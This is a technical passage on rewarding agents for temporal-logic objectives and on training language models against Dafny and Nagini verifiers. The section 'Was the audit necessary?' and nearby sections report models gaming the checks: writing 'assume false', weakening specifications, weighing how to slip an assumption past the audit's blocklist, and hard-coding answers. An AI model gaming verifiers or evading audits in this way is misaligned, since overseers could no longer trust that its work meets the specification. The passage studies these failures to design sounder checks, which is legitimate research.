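A ζ of 0.999 gives the right order here, but it would fail against a policy that accepts 693 times before it stops. For each finite environment, some ζ below 1 is high enough, but the threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

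An ordinary discount factor has a similar weakness. Suppose the support agent can answer a ticket itself or pass it to a specialist. If it answers, it succeeds at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses the ticket for good. The specialist always answers, but takes 50 steps. Using the specialist therefore satisfies the formula F reply with probability 1 rather than 0.9, so it is the better choice. But if a reply gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the specialist's reply has a discounted value of only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so the agent learns to answer the ticket itself. It learns to use the specialist only if γ is above about 0.9979. If the specialist took 500 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.9998, and no γ below 1 is high enough for every delay.

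The artificial goal doesn't penalise delay in this way, but it makes learning slow. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, note that the agent receives its rewards very late on average, so training needs long episodes. Their improved reward is equivalent to a discounted one with what they call a biased discount. The idea follows from writing the earlier score as a sum:

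1 − ζⁿ = (1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζⁿ⁻¹).

The first accepting transition earns 1 − ζ, and each later one earns ζ times as much as the one before. Steps without an accepting transition don't reduce later rewards, so the specialist's 50 steps don't lower its total reward.

Hasanbeig and colleagues proposed another reward for such objectives in 2019, and Bozkurt and colleagues proposed one in 2020 whose discount factors depend on the history of the run. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that Bozkurt and colleagues' objective is PAC-learnable. One condition they give for PAC-learnability is that, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps differ in value by at most ε. G ¬refund doesn't meet this condition, since a single refund after step H changes its value from 1 to 0.

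Their earlier theorem rules out a PAC guarantee for formulas like this one. So Bozkurt and colleagues' reward, with its parameters fixed, can't give every policy the same value as the formula in every environment. If it did, an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for the reward would also have one for the formula. The same argument applies to any reward with a PAC guarantee, however it is designed.

### Postponed duties and partial credit

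Developers usually want an agent to be fast or cheap as well as correct. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) therefore has the agent look for a high discounted reward only among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between a and b at each step, earns 1 for a and 0 for b, and must choose b infinitely often. No policy is best, because any agent that satisfies the formula can earn slightly more by postponing b. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that chooses b only every thousandth step loses about 0.00004 of a possible 100. If b stands for a reply to a customer, the agent has an incentive to keep delaying its replies, and a deadline would limit the delay.

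*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) replaces discounting with the average reward per step for continuing tasks, which have no natural end. Averaging alone would still favour the risky policy over the steady one, 0.5 to 0.1, so the rewards also need careful design.

Rewards based on a true-or-false verdict also come too rarely for an agent to learn much from early attempts. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) replace the verdict with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which combine by minimum and maximum, much like robustness in signal temporal logic. They tested this on 12 standard control and grid problems, measuring success with a separate score that the agent never saw during training. The graded reward beat the true-or-false reward on 11 of the 12, often by less than three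 percentage points. The largest gain was on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, where the score rose from 4.8% to 94.8%. Rewards written by hand for each problem did better than the graded reward on nine of the 12.

Partial credit can also reward an agent more for falling short of the formula than for trying to satisfy it. Suppose an agent is close enough to its goal for the formula to have a value of 0.9. It can stay there safely, or try for the full 1 with a 20% risk of crashing and receiving no further reward. Staying earns 0.9 per step and trying earns 0.8 on average, so the agent learns to stay where it is and never satisfies the formula.

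### Training against a program verifier

The closest experiment on training with proofs instead of tests comes from programming. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. They used Dafny and Nagini, a similar verifier for Python. A precondition states what must hold when someone calls a routine, and a postcondition states what must hold when the routine returns. Both conditions can be written in temporal logic.

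| Requirement | Temporal form | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | G(return → post) | safety |
| Precondition of a routine that the program calls | G(call → pre) | safety |
| Array indices stay within bounds | G in_bounds | safety |
| Termination | F return | liveness |

A run that returns a wrong result has a bad prefix, but one that never returns violates only the termination requirement. To prove termination, the programmer names a quantity that shrinks on every pass through a loop and can't shrink forever. This is the same idea as a supermartingale certificate, without the randomness. These specifications barely constrain the order of events, so the experiment is evidence about proof as a training signal rather than about temporal logic.

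The study has two tasks. In code generation, the harder one, the model receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof. In annotation repair, it receives a correct program and writes the missing proof annotations. It has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read the errors and revise.

A model can pass the verifier without proving the original specification in two ways. It can change the specification, for example by weakening a postcondition or strengthening a precondition to exclude difficult inputs. It can also assume what it was supposed to prove. The statement "assume false" is enough, because anything follows from a falsehood.

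An audit therefore checks every submission, and its verdict overrides the verifier's. It extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. It also searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as assumptions, axioms and instructions to skip part of the program. The score is

s = Ω − 1·[audit failed] − 3·[unproved claim assumed] + 2·[verified and audit passed],

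where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ω is the weighted share of the required proof steps that the verifier accepts. Suppose a specification requires two postconditions, with a weight of 1 for that category, and termination, with a weight of 0.25. A program that fails one postcondition gets

Ω = (1 × ½ + 0.25 × 1) / 1.25 = 0.6.

The environment fixes the list of required steps before the model starts, so the model can't raise Ω by setting itself easy ones. The scores rank the possible outcomes like this:

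| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Full proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should show | −2 or less |

### Results on new programs

The table shows how often a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a verified program on held-out parts of DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs. The pass-or-fail reward was 1 for a sound proof of the original specification and 0 otherwise.

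| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Graded reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The training method compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same score and the model learns nothing, whereas their scores under Ω can still differ. Part of the 93.5% comes from a second model, trained on annotation repair, that completes unfinished proofs; without it, the rate was 88.7%.

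The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the held-out programs, so the absolute figures are probably somewhat too high. They chose the pass-or-fail checkpoint the same way, and a gap of 22.5 percentage points on 124 programs is too large for this to explain. The model's success rate at generating verified Rust code also rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although its training included neither Rust nor the Rust verifier, so it learned more than how to score well on one benchmark.

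The same reward didn't always generalise. In an earlier version, Ma, Zhang and colleagues used a training method that also learns to predict the reward. The training reward rose while the share of held-out programs that the model could verify fell. They explain that the predictor learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to spot, and neglected Ω, which measures progress on the proof. A sound verifier therefore doesn't prevent a model from over-fitting to the reward built on it.

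### A wrong program with full partial credit

One of the published transcripts also shows a weakness in Ω. The model had to write a program that finds two numbers in an unsorted list that add up to a target. It first wrote an algorithm that works only on sorted lists, with loop invariants (claims that should hold on every pass through a loop) that the program didn't maintain. Dafny reported the faulty invariants but still assumed they held when it checked the postconditions, so the postconditions passed. For code generation, Ω counts only the steps that the specification requires, so the wrong program got the full 1.0. When the model later wrote a correct algorithm without invariants, Dafny couldn't prove the postconditions, and Ω fell to 0.67.

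An unproved invariant can thus have much the same effect as a forbidden assumption, and the audit allows it. The damage is limited, because the wrong program doesn't verify and can't receive the bonus of 2. But if every attempt in a group fails, training may reinforce the wrong program over the correct one. The results suggest that this happened too rarely to matter much, or that the bonus outweighed it.

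### Was the audit necessary?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues report no training run without the audit. Even the pass-or-fail reward required a sound proof. The study therefore can't show how much cheating the audit prevented, though it shows that opportunities to cheat existed.

In one episode, the specification required a whole number z with x < z² < y whenever y − x > 2. No such z exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model identified the problem and wrote "assume false", which made Dafny accept the whole program. The audit lowered the score from 3 to −3. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the list of forbidden constructs, but it reached its length limit before submitting anything. EvilGenie also found that agents hard-coded answers more often when faulty tests left them little chance of passing honestly.

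In another episode, the model submitted an almost empty program, which Dafny accepted because nothing was left to prove. This looks more like a formatting mistake than a trick, but training would still have reinforced it.

At the start of training on DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, the rate fell almost to zero. These aren't rates of cheating, because the audit also fails harmless changes, such as rewriting one kind of loop as another in a program the model was supposed to leave alone. The audit can also miss cheating. It compares specifications thoroughly, because the original is known, but its search for forbidden constructs depends on a list, as the researchers acknowledge. A model that found a construct missing from the list would also lower the measured failure rate.

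### Proofs and repository patches

A verified program is useful only if the software that people run behaves like it. The researchers tested this on SWE-Proof, which pairs real bug reports from Python projects with formal specifications of the correct behaviour. The model had to write both a small Nagini program with a proof and a patch for the project itself. A patch counted as resolving the issue if it passed tests that the model never saw. On 109 held-out issues, the share that the model resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

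The training reward included test results on the training issues, so this gain doesn't show that proof can replace tests. There was also no comparison with a model trained on the tests alone. Without the helper model, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear trend during training.

At the final evaluation, the model proved its Nagini program correct for 87.2% of the 109 issues but resolved only 72.5%. For at least 16 issues, therefore, the proof succeeded but the patch failed. The proof covers the Nagini program on all inputs, but the patch may behave differently from that program. Only the tests could detect such a difference, because only they ran the patched software.

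### What must stay out of the agent's reach

Developers can show an agent its formula, such as the refund rule, because the agent can satisfy it on every run only by obeying it. They have to keep a test suite secret because an agent that has access to the inputs can store the answers. If they check the formula only on sampled runs, they must keep the inputs for those runs secret too.

The agent must not be able to change the formula, the program that evaluates it or the records that supply its labels. To test patches, Ma, Zhang and colleagues used a fresh copy of the project, cut off network access, and discarded any edits to test files, configuration and start-up scripts. They could do this because the model's output is text, which a program can inspect before it is scored.

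A support agent also acts on the world that its formula describes. Disabling the page where customers upload receipts has the same effect as strengthening a precondition in the specification, but the specification stays the same, so an audit of its text would miss the change. The developer therefore also has to protect the upload page and the intake form, or add requirements that they stay open.

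### Should some formulas be held out?

A held-out test shows whether success carries over to other inputs. Once a proof covers every run of an accurate model, no inputs are left on which to test the same formula. The developer can still hold out a different formula to test whether an agent trained on some of the requirements also meets others.

The held-out formula must not follow from the ones used in training, since any agent that satisfies those would satisfy it too. It should follow from the agent's written instructions, because otherwise a violation shows only that nobody told the agent the rule. Suppose the company's policy forbids paying a refund twice, but the developer trains the agent only on the refund and reply rules. The formula G(refund → X(¬refund W ticket)) tests whether the agent has learned to follow the policy or only the two rules it was rewarded for.

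The study's "hidden probes" are close to this idea. In annotation repair, the environment takes intermediate claims from a reference proof, hides them from the model and checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove them. Each probe must be a separate assertion. When the researchers inserted probes as loop invariants instead, the verifier could use them as assumptions, and even programs with meaningless annotations passed most of the probes.

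But the results of these probes count towards the reward, so they aren't held out from training, even though the model can't see the probes. Some agents in *Building to the Test* likewise tailored what they built to tests whose code they couldn't read. A formula is held out only if its verdict doesn't influence the agent's training, the choice of checkpoint or the wording of the prompt.

A good result on held-out formulas is also weaker evidence than a good result on fresh conversations. A developer can calculate a bound on the failure rate from conversations drawn at random from real use, but held-out formulas give no such bound, because nobody can draw requirements at random from everything an author wants. If the agent pays someone twice, the developer will want to train against that or block it, and will then need a new held-out formula for the next evaluation.
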